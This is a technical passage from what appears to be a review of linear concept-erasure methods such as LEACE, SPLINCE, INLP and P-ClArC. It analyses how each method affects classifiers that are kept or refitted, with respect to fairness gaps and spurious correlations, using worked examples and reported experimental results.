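| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.008 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.111 |
| 10 | 1.826 | 1.694 |

The errors are equal at λ = 0, as the theorem implies. They also converge under very strong penalties, because both classifiers then shrink towards a constant prediction with an error of 2. With λ = 1, refitting after LEACE gives a higher error than keeping the original classifier, whose error was 1. The four points are the whole population here, so there is no overfitting to prevent and the penalty only increases the error.

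Among all projections with a given kernel, the orthogonal one requires weights at least as large as any oblique one does to produce the same score. If u is the effective weight vector of the score, the smallest weights that produce it are the part of u that lies in the projection's range. The orthogonal projection's range contains all of u, whereas an oblique projection's range may contain only a shorter part. For the same score, the penalty on the weights is therefore never larger after LEACE than after SAL, though this alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new data.

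The equivalence can also fail when the logistic regression has no penalty. If a linear classifier can separate the professions perfectly in the projected training data, no weights are optimal, because scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the loss further. The result then depends on the optimiser and when it stops, and both can be sensitive to the choice of range.

### With least squares, LEACE makes refitting unnecessary

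The four-point example is a case of a more general result that follows from the formulas for LEACE. If the original classifier is an ordinary least-squares fit, it is still optimal for the projected representations after LEACE, so refitting changes nothing.

Let s be the least-squares fit of the target y on the representation x, with a constant and no penalty. For a profession, y can be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A linear fit with a constant minimizes squared error exactly when its error averages zero and is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, so y − s has both properties.

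After LEACE, the unchanged classifier gives the score

s′ = s − k(ẑ − p), with k = Cov(s, z)/Var(ẑ),

where ẑ is the least-squares prediction of the attribute and p is its average. The new error is

y − s′ = (y − s) + k(ẑ − p).

A refitted classifier can only use linear scores t that are uncorrelated with the attribute z. The first part of the error, y − s, is uncorrelated with all linear scores, including every such t. The second part is also uncorrelated with t, because Cov(ẑ, t) = Cov(z, t) = 0. The whole error is therefore uncorrelated with every t, so s′ is already the best available score.

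The same steps give the cost of the erasure. The two parts of the error are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error rises by exactly

Cov(s, z)²/Var(ẑ).

No refit can lower this figure, because it is the price of using only scores that don't covary with the attribute.

This argument fails for the orthogonal projection. With c = Σxz as before, the projection adds a multiple of c · (x − μ) to the error, and this term generally correlates with scores that a refit could use. It is uncorrelated with all of them only if c is a principal direction of the data, in which case the orthogonal projection and LEACE are the same. Otherwise refitting helps, and by the equivalence theorem the refitted classifier makes the same predictions that LEACE gives without refitting.

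Leaving a least-squares classifier unchanged after LEACE gives the same predictions as refitting it after any projection with the same kernel, and it requires no new task labels. Because the predictions are the same, refitting can't widen the TPR gap. The result also holds for attributes with several categories, and for 28 professions that each have their own 0-or-1 target. It is exact only if the classifier and the eraser are fitted on the same data, and approximate otherwise.

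### Why logistic regression differs

Most classifiers in these experiments are logistic regressions, for which the result is only approximate. A logistic regression turns a score into a probability, and at its optimum the error (the label minus the probability) is uncorrelated with every available score. LEACE changes each score by a multiple of ẑ − p, but the probabilities don't change in proportion. Lowering a score by 0.5 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.984. The change in the error is therefore not a multiple of ẑ − p, and it may correlate with scores that a refitted classifier can use.

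The difference should be small if the original probabilities are all moderate, because the curve from scores to probabilities is nearly straight in that range. It can be larger if the classifier is very confident about some people and unsure about others. Also, the weights with the lowest logistic loss don't necessarily give the highest accuracy.

In *LEACE*, refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so the old weights were only slightly worse than the best available. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the logistic loss, a penalty, and differences between training and test data on this change. Refitting had a much larger effect on the TPR gap. Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can misclassify different people, so refitting for a small gain in accuracy can change the gap a lot.

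### Fairness gains that survive a new classifier

Refitting the classifier completely undoes a change made only to the classifier. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026), a study of methods that make a model forget whole classes rather than an attribute, tests each method with both the deployed classifier and a new linear classifier trained on the model's features. When the network that computes the features is frozen, methods that edit the model's weights can alter only the final classifier, so a new classifier performs exactly as it would have on the original model.

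LEACE removes the representations' covariance with gender, and refitting the classifier cannot restore it. But the low TPR gap of 0.084 depended partly on the old classifier's weights. The refitted classifier kept about 35% of the original reduction in the gap.

Fairness gains can survive refitting better when the network itself is trained for fairness. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trains an encoder and a classifier together, with a penalty based on distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. The experimenters then froze the encoder, discarded the classifier and trained a new one with a hidden layer, using only the prediction loss. This is a harder test than a linear refit, because a classifier with a hidden layer can also use nonlinear traces of the attribute. The new classifier kept 92.2% of the reduction in the TPR gap on the biographies and 98.4%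 on the MOJI dataset. Across five datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points. However, this method requires training the encoder, which linear erasure is meant to avoid.

The type of new classifier matters as well. *FairSplit* (2026) splits a representation into parts and classifies from the part meant to be fair, and its theoretical guarantee assumes a linear classifier. On photographs of celebrities, the ordinary model with a linear classifier had an equal-opportunity gap (the difference in true positive rates between groups) of 36.8 percentage points. FairSplit reduced the gap to 2.6 with a linear classifier and 4.4 with a nonlinear one. On a broader measure that also covers false positives, FairSplit scored 5.2 with the linear classifier and 11.0 with the nonlinear one. These figures vary considerably between training runs, but their direction agrees with the paper's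 explanation that a nonlinear classifier can use sensitive information that a linear one cannot. They support the explanation of the LEACE result only indirectly, because the refitted classifier there was still linear and could gain only from differences that guardedness leaves within professions.

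## Can a better choice of projection spare an unchanged classifier?

Both the range and the kernel of the projection affect an unchanged classifier. LEACE sets the range without using the task label, so it may remove variation in the classifier's scores that is needed to recognise a profession. SPLINCE instead sets the range to preserve task-relevant information.

### How SPLINCE works

Holstege and colleagues impose two conditions on the projection:

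PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy,

where Σxy is the covariance between the representation and the task label y, defined in the same way as Σxz. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps every coordinate's covariance with the task label exactly as it was. Many projections meet both conditions, and SPLINCE is the one that changes the representations least in mean square. Holstege and colleagues proved that it is unique.

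For a binary attribute and a single task label, the steps are:

1. Centre and whiten the representation, as in LEACE, to get W(x − μ). The two covariance vectors become a = WΣxz and t = WΣxy.
2. Write the whitened point as αa + βt + m, where α and β are numbers and m is at right angles to both a and t.
3. Delete αa and keep βt + m.
4. Undo the whitening and add back the mean.

SPLINCE differs from LEACE only in the third step. LEACE uses an orthogonal projection, which deletes everything along a, including the part of βt that points in that direction. SPLINCE instead uses an oblique projection that leaves βt unchanged.

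If a and t are at right angles, βt has no component along a, and the two methods coincide. This happens when the least-squares predictions of the attribute and the task label, ẑ and ŷ, are uncorrelated. If a and t are parallel, the second step is impossible and SPLINCE doesn't exist, because P would have to send the same direction to zero and leave it unchanged. With several task labels, such as the 28 professions, SPLINCE keeps the covariance with all of them, and it doesn't exist if some linear combination of their vectors equals a.

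Unlike LEACE, SPLINCE needs task labels. Someone who has enough labels to estimate Σxy can often refit a small classifier too, so SPLINCE is most useful when refitting is ruled out for a reason other than a lack of labels.

### What it does to the scores

The effect on a score s has nearly the same form as for LEACE. Let e be the part of ẑ that ŷ cannot predict linearly, that is, the residual from a regression of ẑ on ŷ. For a binary attribute, it follows from the definitions that

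s(r(x)) = s(x) − [Cov(s, z)/Var(e)] × e(x).

Here e replaces ẑ − p in the LEACE formula. Because e is uncorrelated with the task label, subtracting it leaves Cov(s, y) unchanged.

This restriction makes the edit larger. If r is the correlation between ẑ and ŷ, then Var(e) = (1 − r²)Var(ẑ), and so

mean squared score change under SPLINCE = (change under LEACE)/(1 − r²).

For every linear classifier, SPLINCE changes scores a third more than LEACE when r is 0.5, about five times as much when r is 0.9, and fifty times as much when r is 0.99.

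In return, the score keeps its covariance with the task label. Under LEACE, that covariance can shrink a lot, or even change sign if the classifier was right mostly because it relied on the attribute. But keeping the covariance doesn't necessarily keep the accuracy, and it can be the wrong goal.

### The four points again

In the four-point example, the representation is (X₁, X₁ + Z), the attribute is Z, and the classifier outputs the second coordinate, which is also the target. The covariance with the attribute is (0, 1) and the covariance with the target is (1, 2). SPLINCE has to send the first vector to zero and keep the second, and only one linear map does that:

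(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 2x₁).

After SPLINCE, the unchanged classifier outputs 2X₁. Its scores for the four points are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the targets are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The covariance with the target is still 2, as intended, but the mean squared error is 2, the same as for a constant prediction of 0. After LEACE, the classifier outputs X₁ and has an error of 1.

Half of the original covariance of 2 came from X₁ and half from Z. Once Z is removed, all of it must come from X₁, so SPLINCE doubles the weight of X₁. The covariance that SPLINCE preserves therefore includes the part that came from the classifier's use of the attribute.

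The scores have the same signs as under LEACE, so a classifier that predicts "yes" for positive scores makes the same decisions after either method. More generally, if the original classifier is a least-squares fit of a single task label, SPLINCE gives the LEACE score with its deviations from the average multiplied by 1/(1 − r²). This rescaling preserves the ranking of people but changes the squared error. LEACE adds r²Var(s) to the original error, while SPLINCE adds r²Var(s)/(1 − r²), so SPLINCE does worse than a constant guess once r² exceeds one half.

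For a least-squares classifier, SPLINCE cannot achieve lower squared error than LEACE, because LEACE already gives the classifier the best available scores. SPLINCE can help more when the classifier wasn't fitted to the label being preserved. One example is the output layer of a language model, whose weights come from predicting the next word in all kinds of text.

### Llama models with an unchanged last layer

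Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on Llama models, a family of language models from Meta, without retraining the last layer. One test uses prompts that mention a profession. Some professions suggest a gender only by stereotype, while others do so by definition. A nurse may be a man, for example, but a waitress is a woman. The projection should remove the stereotype and keep the fact. One coefficient measures how strongly a model's output follows the stereotype, and another how strongly it follows the factual gender. The factual coefficients were:

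| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both models depended most on factual gender after SPLINCE and least after SAL. On Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE came closest to the original model's level of dependence. On Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE exceeded that level, and LEACE came closer to it. A developer who wants correct pronouns may not mind the excess, but a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves without the stereotype would be studying a model that responds more strongly to factual gender than the original did.

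The erased stereotype gives less reason to prefer one method over another. The log-odds of "he" against "she" as the next word is the difference between two logits, so it is a linear score of the representation that enters the output layer. If they edit that representation, all three methods remove the score's covariance with the stereotype label on the data used for fitting, and SPLINCE also preserves its covariance with the factual label on those data. The factual coefficient can still change, because it also depends on the other variables in the regression and on the prompts used for testing.

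The second test used Winobias, a set of sentences that each contain two professions and a pronoun. The model has to work out which profession the pronoun refers to. Some sentences match gender stereotypes and others go against them, so a model that relies on stereotypes will make mistakes, and erasure can raise its accuracy. SPLINCE raised accuracy the most in two of the three Llama models. This is encouraging, but one exception in three is a lot, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory that predicts when SPLINCE will do better than other projections.

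They also report failures when they applied SPLINCE in the middle layers of a model. This may be because the preserved covariance carries over only to linear scores, whereas the later layers are nonlinear. The larger edit may also give those layers inputs unlike those in training.

Experiments that train a classifier after erasure can't show which projection is best for an unchanged one. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compared erasers on four datasets, using features from networks that had not been trained for the tasks. LEACE and SPLINCE had identical worst-group accuracy on three datasets, including Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs (13.71%), and differed by about half a percentage point on biographies (59.47% and 58.98%). The equivalence theorem predicts near-identical figures if the task classifier was fitted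 after the projection. These results don't count against SPLINCE in the Llama setting, where the classifier keeps its old weights.

### When the task and the attribute nearly coincide

The second condition becomes expensive when the directions of the task and the attribute are close together. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved a lower bound on the cost. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 with inner product ρ. If a matrix P keeps u and removes v, so that Pu = u and Pv = 0, then

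‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector.

The vector u − ρv is the part of u at right angles to v, and its length is √(1 − ρ²). Since P removes v and leaves u unchanged, it maps this vector to u, which has length 1. When u and v nearly coincide, u − ρv is very short, so P must stretch it a lot to reach length 1.

| ρ | Smallest possible stretch |
|---|---|
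| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 |

The bound applies to SPLINCE, with u along Σxy and v along Σxz. In the four-point example, these directions have an inner product of 2/√5, or about 0.89, so the stretch must be at least √5. SPLINCE stretches by exactly this amount when it sends (1, 0) to (1, 2). In whitened coordinates, where the inner product of the two directions is r, SPLINCE always attains the bound. The square of that stretch is 1/(1 − r²), which is also the factor by which SPLINCE's score changes exceed those of LEACE.

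A large stretch matters most for unusual inputs. If few training examples vary along the stretched direction, the average edit can look harmless even though a new example that varies along it gets an extreme score. The stretch also magnifies errors in the estimated covariances. When the two directions nearly coincide, even a small error in either one is large relative to the difference between them, which SPLINCE depends on.

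At |ρ| = 1 no linear map can meet both conditions. Samanta and colleagues built this case in small networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct the features. They placed features A and B in exactly opposite directions and compared several edits in the same 30 trained networks. They used AUROC to measure how well the output for B still detected B. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, and 0.5 is chance.

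Before any edit, the AUROC for B was 0.853 and the mean squared error for A was 0.0203. LEACE reduced the AUROC to 0.502 but more than doubled the error for A, to 0.0440. Removing B's direction with an orthogonal projection gave similar figures (0.499 and 0.0457). No choice of range could have avoided the increase in error, because the two features share a single axis.

Samanta and colleagues also left the representation unchanged and trained B's output weights and bias to suppress its output. This lowered the AUROC for B to 0.504 and left the error for A unchanged, but it only hid the information about B, which remained in the representation. In a separate set of 100 such networks, restoring only the bias of B's output raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815.

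They also give a version of the bound for edits that are only approximately right. Suppose P may stretch vectors by at most a factor K, moves u by a distance of at most δ, and leaves v with a length of at most ε. Then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.99 and K = 2, the right-hand side is 0.72, so an edit that removes v completely (ε = 0) must move u by at least 72% of its length. Doing less damage to the task requires either allowing a larger stretch or leaving some trace of the attribute.

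### Accepting some remaining covariance

The simplest way to leave a trace of the attribute is to apply only part of an edit. If each representation moves a fraction λ of the way from x to its LEACE output, the unchanged classifier's score keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its covariance with the attribute, and the mean squared score change is λ² times that of full LEACE. Removing half of the covariance therefore causes only a quarter of the mean squared change. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for full erasure, no affine edit achieves this reduction with a smaller change.

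The protection lasts only while the classifier stays unchanged. For any λ below 1, refitting the classifier can undo the partial edit, just as it can undo the rescaling edits that Razdan and Balamurugan studied.

A more selective option is to remove only directions that say more about the attribute than about the task. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, fit two logistic regressions at the same time, one for the task and one for the attribute, and require their weight vectors to be at right angles. They repeat this to find further directions. A direction counts as part of the attribute only if it passes two statistical tests:

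- It predicts the attribute better than always guessing the majority class.
- It predicts the attribute better than it predicts the task.

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) projects out the directions that pass its tests, the second of which protects the task information. On artificial data in which the task and attribute features had a correlation of 0.8, INLP removed a direction that predicted the task better than the attribute, whereas JSE left the task information in place. But JSE doesn't enforce PΣxz = 0, so a linear classifier may still recover some of the attribute.

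JSE requires the directions it removes to be at right angles to the task directions it finds. An unchanged classifier whose weights lie entirely within those task directions would therefore keep every score exactly, along with all of its covariance with the attribute. An ordinary classifier, trained without the right-angle requirement, will usually have some weight along the removed directions, so its scores will change. The experiments in the JSE paper don't measure the effect on an unchanged classifier, because they train a new linear classifier after the projection.

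*OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) rotates word vectors instead of deleting a direction from them. It takes one direction for gender and one for occupation, keeps one fixed, and rotates the other until the two are at right angles. Other vectors rotate only within the plane that the two directions span, by an angle that depends on where they point. A linear score therefore doesn't change if its weights are at right angles to that plane.

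Making two directions perpendicular is a weaker condition than guardedness, since coordinates along perpendicular directions can still be correlated in the data. *VERB* (2021), which presents a tool for visualising such edits, similarly cautions that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as a whole but doesn't remove every association between them.

Dev and colleagues tested whether the weaker edit preserves legitimate information about gender. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "The doctor bought a bagel" leaves open whether a woman bought one, so the right answer is neutral. "The lady bought a bagel" does imply that a woman bought one and contradicts that a man did. For models built on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, the shares of correct answers were:

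| Word vectors | Neutral | Implied | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| One orthogonal projection | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| INLP, 35 rounds | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| OSCaR | 41.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

OSCaR beat the single projection in all three columns, though by less than two points on the neutral sentences. INLP reduced stereotyped answers much more, but it also lost the most legitimate information. Dev and colleagues got a better result with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. OSCaR raised the neutral share from 32.1% to 58.8% and kept the other two scores above 98%. However, they fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights after the edit, so the network could adapt to the new vectors. When they froze the edited first layer during fine-tuning, the results varied too much between runs to be useful.

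Another approach is to limit where an edit can move a representation. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that natural representations occupy a thin, curved region of the space. It trains a nonlinear classifier for the attribute and moves each representation in small steps that weaken that classifier's prediction. Each step can only go in directions in which nearby natural representations also vary, and can be no longer than a set fraction of the distance to those neighbours. An unchanged classifier might benefit, because its inputs would resemble its training data. *MANCE* instead measures the surviving information by training new classifiers on the edited representations, which can find it even where the old weights would miss it.

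## What happens when the link between attribute and task changes?

An eraser removes the covariance between representation and attribute only on data similar to the data used to fit it. If the association between gender and profession is weaker in later data, both the classifier's weights and the projection may be wrong for that data. Such a change is also a reason to erase, because a classifier that relies on gender makes more mistakes when gender no longer predicts profession.

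### Four groups

In this invented example, half of the people are professors (y = 1) and half are not (y = −1), and half are men (z = 1) and half women (z = −1). In the training data, 90% of professors are men and 90% of the others are women, so the correlation between y and z is 0.8. The representation has two coordinates: x₁ is y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and x₂ equals z. The best logistic regression on these data predicts "professor" when the score

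s = 2x₁ + 2.2x₂

is positive, so it relies heavily on gender. LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − 0.8z, 0), and the unchanged classifier then computes 2x₁ − 1.6z.

| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 45% | 98.2% | 57.9% |
| Female professors | 5% | 46.1% | 96.4% |
| Men in other jobs | 5% | 46.1% | 96.4% |
| Women in other jobs | 45% | 98.2% | 57.9% |

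On data like the training data, erasure lowers overall accuracy from 93.0% to 61.8%, but when the four groups are equally large, it raises accuracy from 72.1% to 77.2%. Worst-group accuracy rises from 46.1% to 57.9%, though the groups with the highest accuracy before erasure now have the lowest. Mean projection and SPLINCE produce the same decisions as LEACE here, because removing one of two dimensions leaves only one possible score, up to scale.

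### A projection fitted to the old association

The term −1.6z lowers every man's score. In the training data, it offsets the higher values of x₁ that men have on average because more of them are professors. When men and women are equally likely to be professors, there is nothing to offset, so women score higher than men on average. On such data, the covariance between score and gender is 2.2 before erasure and −1.6 after.

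The same calculation works for any representation of the form

x = μ + y d_y + z d_z + noise,

where d_y and d_z are the task and attribute directions and the noise averages zero in each group. If both labels are 1 or −1 with equal frequency and have correlation κ, then Σxz = d_z + κd_y. A projection fitted to these data removes that combined direction. On new data with correlation κ′, the remaining covariance is

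P(d_z + κ′d_y) = (κ′ − κ)Pd_y.

It is zero only if the association is unchanged or the projection has removed the task direction entirely. The projection also removes some task signal only because the attribute and task labels were correlated in training.

Fitting the eraser on data that weights the four groups equally avoids this, because κ is then zero and the projection removes only d_z. In the example, the erased representation is (x₁, 0), and the old classifier is right for 84.1% of each group, whatever the group sizes. Balancing the groups requires task labels and enough examples of the smallest group. It also means that the original data is no longer linearly guarded after erasure, because x₁ still predicts gender there through profession.

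The formula assumes that the contributions of the task and the attribute are additive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this nearly true in Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with other backgrounds. A network's scores for a composite image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background.

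In language models, the attribute direction may depend on context. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate one direction that all contexts share, plus a correction for each context. They trained on data where the context strongly predicted the label, then weakened, removed or reversed that link in the test data. Their method recognised grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity more accurately than standard methods. They tested recognition and steering but not erasure, so the effect on an unchanged classifier is unknown.

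### Directions taken from a classifier

INLP uses the weights of a trained attribute classifier, and these weights can mix attribute and task less predictably. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier may use task features even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches this solution if it trains long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate. If the task features also point to the correct gender for the few examples nearest the boundary, giving those features a little weight moves these examples further from it. The classifier therefore gives them weight even though its accuracy cannot improve.

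Projecting out the attribute classifier's weight vector then mixes attribute and task features. A profession classifier that previously ignored gender may give different answers for two people in the same profession just because their genders differ. Further rounds of INLP can remove more of the representation, and eventually nothing may be left.

Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same attribute value, so the attribute could not help predict the task label. They then ran INLP and kept the classifiers frozen. An ideal eraser would not have affected their accuracy. On synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it fell faster the more often the task and attribute labels agreed.

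Real text gave similar results. When the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another and the attribute was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every level of association except zero. In two tasks with tweets, it fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP early can make the classifier more sensitive to the attribute. In the synthetic data with 80% agreement between the labels, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the attribute in a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. Amnesic probing with INLP can therefore be misread in the way Haghighatkhah and colleagues warned about.

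LEACE removes only one dimension for a binary attribute, so it can't gradually degrade the representation in this way. It can still harm a classifier that doesn't rely on the attribute. In the four-group example, a classifier that uses only x₁ is correct for 84.1% of each group. Applying LEACE, as fitted on the training data, changes this classifier's score to x₁ − 0.8z, so it makes the same decisions as the classifier that relied on gender does after erasure.

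Kumar and colleagues propose, as a sanity check, that a removal method should not turn a clean classifier into one that uses the attribute. In the example, every linearly guarding projection fails this check unless it makes the score constant, because x₁ covaries with gender in the training data and only a contribution from x₂ can cancel that covariance.

Experiments with images support estimating an attribute's direction from covariance rather than from a classifier's weights, and using data in which the attribute is not associated with the task. Bareeva and colleagues inserted a green box into synthetic pictures of birds and recorded how a network's internal representation changed. They compared this change with two estimates of the box's direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. With ordinary training examples, the similarity was 0.563 for the covariance estimate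 and 0.042 for the classifier's weights. With pairs of images that differed only in the box, it was 0.824 and 0.101. Both patterns also held for light reflections in photographs of skin lesions, though the differences were smaller.

### SPLINCE under a varying association

Holstege and colleagues varied the association between attribute and task in two experiments. One task was to tell professors from other people in Bias in Bios, with gender as the attribute. The other was to detect toxic text, with the text's language as the attribute. They tested the classifiers on data with no association between the two labels.

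They report that SPLINCE outperformed the other methods on Bias in Bios, but they plot overall and worst-group accuracy for each eraser without listing the values. At an association of 0.9, LEACE kept 7% of the covariance with the task label and SAL kept 0.1%, whereas SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction.

However, Holstege and colleagues refitted the classifier after each projection, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL should have given the same predictions, because they share a kernel. Their results probably differed because a classifier needs large weights to use the little task signal that LEACE or SAL leaves.

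The accuracy of an unchanged classifier could differ more between erasers, because its weights are fixed. It could also differ less, because shrinking all scores towards the threshold changes no yes-or-no decisions. In the four-group example, an unchanged classifier makes the same decisions after all three erasers. SPLINCE and LEACE share a kernel, so if SPLINCE is fitted on data where the attribute and task are associated, it can leave covariance with the attribute in the test data, as LEACE does.

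### Unchanged image classifiers

An unchanged classifier can do well if the edit removes the attribute and nothing else. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds images, 95% of which had a background that matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. Another network, trained only on matching backgrounds, went from 38.4% to 94%. (With grey backgrounds there are only two groups, one for each type of bird.)

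Most attributes are harder to remove from the input, so P-ClArC removes them from the representation. It computes

r(x) = x − vvᵀ(x − μ⁻),

where v is the artifact's direction, scaled to length 1, and μ⁻ is the mean representation of images without the artifact.

Bareeva and colleagues found that removing a direction with P-ClArC can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. They put a green box into a third of the training images of one bird class and relabelled those images as the other class, so the network learned to predict the second class whenever the box was present. P-ClArC raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 network on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered it on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. Clean images of the second class also had high values along the removed direction, so the projection pushed them towards the first class. In another experiment, which removed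 ten artifacts, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6%.

Their alternative, R-ClArC, applies the projection only when it seems necessary. One version projects if the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, a second if a separate classifier detects the artifact, and a third only if both conditions hold. With the second version, ResNet18 correctly classified 97.6% of clean images and 97.0% of images with the green box.

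They also tested three networks on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which band-aids, skin markers and reflections correlate with the diagnosis. In one test set, they added a reflection to every image.

| Network and test images | No projection | Always project | Project by predicted class | Require class and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
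| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| ResNet18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

Projecting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 percentage points. Projecting only when both conditions were met lowered it by less than one point, but on images with reflections this helped VGG16 much less than projecting every time. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to conditions that sometimes fail to trigger. A conditional edit is not an affine map, so the guarantees for linear erasure don't apply to it.

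Some classifiers rely so heavily on the attribute that they fail when it is erased. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) studies classifiers that work from scores for named concepts, such as "cat". In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained to recognise beds in pictures that also showed cats, then tested on pictures that showed dogs instead. Setting the cat score to zero without retraining reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on beds to 0%, while a nonlinear classifier still had 82.0% accuracy. The paper concludes that the linear classifier had relied entirely on cats. Setting the score to zero instead of its mean may also have contributed to the drop.

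An edit can also miss part of the attribute. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-lesion classifier that used red skin, plasters and rulers as cues. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images. After this edit, however, a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining on data without the artifacts greatly reduced this sensitivity. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that RR-ClArC, a variant that fine-tunes the network, generally performs better than P-ClArC.

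### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Retraining the last layer may make a classifier robust without erasure. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues discard the last layer and train a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. The attribute stays in the representation, but it no longer helps to predict the task label, so the new classifier should rely on it less.

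They tested DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the attribute is gender. MultiNLI is the contradiction task with negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the attributes are mentions of demographic groups.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, DFR | Average, original | Average, DFR |
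|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they reflect accuracy on data with the old association. DFR lowered this average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points and raised accuracy on the worst group by 8.8 to 41.4 points. It did about as well as Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to do well on the worst group.

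These experiments don't include linear erasers, but the four-group example allows a comparison. Refitting on balanced data without erasure gives the score 2x₁, the same score as leaving the classifier unchanged and fitting LEACE on balanced data. Both approaches need examples labelled with both task and attribute. On real data, refitting can also increase the weight of task features to which the old classifier gave little weight. A balanced eraser can still be used when the weights must stay fixed.

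DFR can only use features that the network has already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on images stripped of their normal texture, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

Later work has reduced the need for group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that retrains the last layer on held-out examples, giving more weight to those with a high loss, so the data need not be balanced by group. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

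## What if the unchanged classifier is the rest of a deep network?

A projection can also go in the middle of a network, where all the layers after it act as the unchanged classifier. Researchers do this with language models to find out at which layer a piece of information matters. But the later layers are nonlinear, so most of the guarantees for linear scores don't apply to them.

### What later layers can do to an edit

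The layer after the edit first multiplies its input by weights, which can absorb the projection just as a linear classifier's weights can. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one coordinate of the projected representation is always 0 for men, and is 1 or −1 equally often for women. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier cannot use this coordinate to predict gender. ReLU turns every −1 into 0, which raises the women's average to 0.5 and leaves the men's at 0, so a linear classifier can predict gender again one layer after the erasure.

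LEACE is also no longer guaranteed to change the output the least. A small edit changes an output score by roughly the score's gradient at x multiplied by the edit. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, but a deep network's gradient varies with the input. The theorem behind LEACE assumes that movement in a given direction matters equally for every input, so some other guarding map may change the network's output less. For a large edit, the gradient may not predict the change at all.

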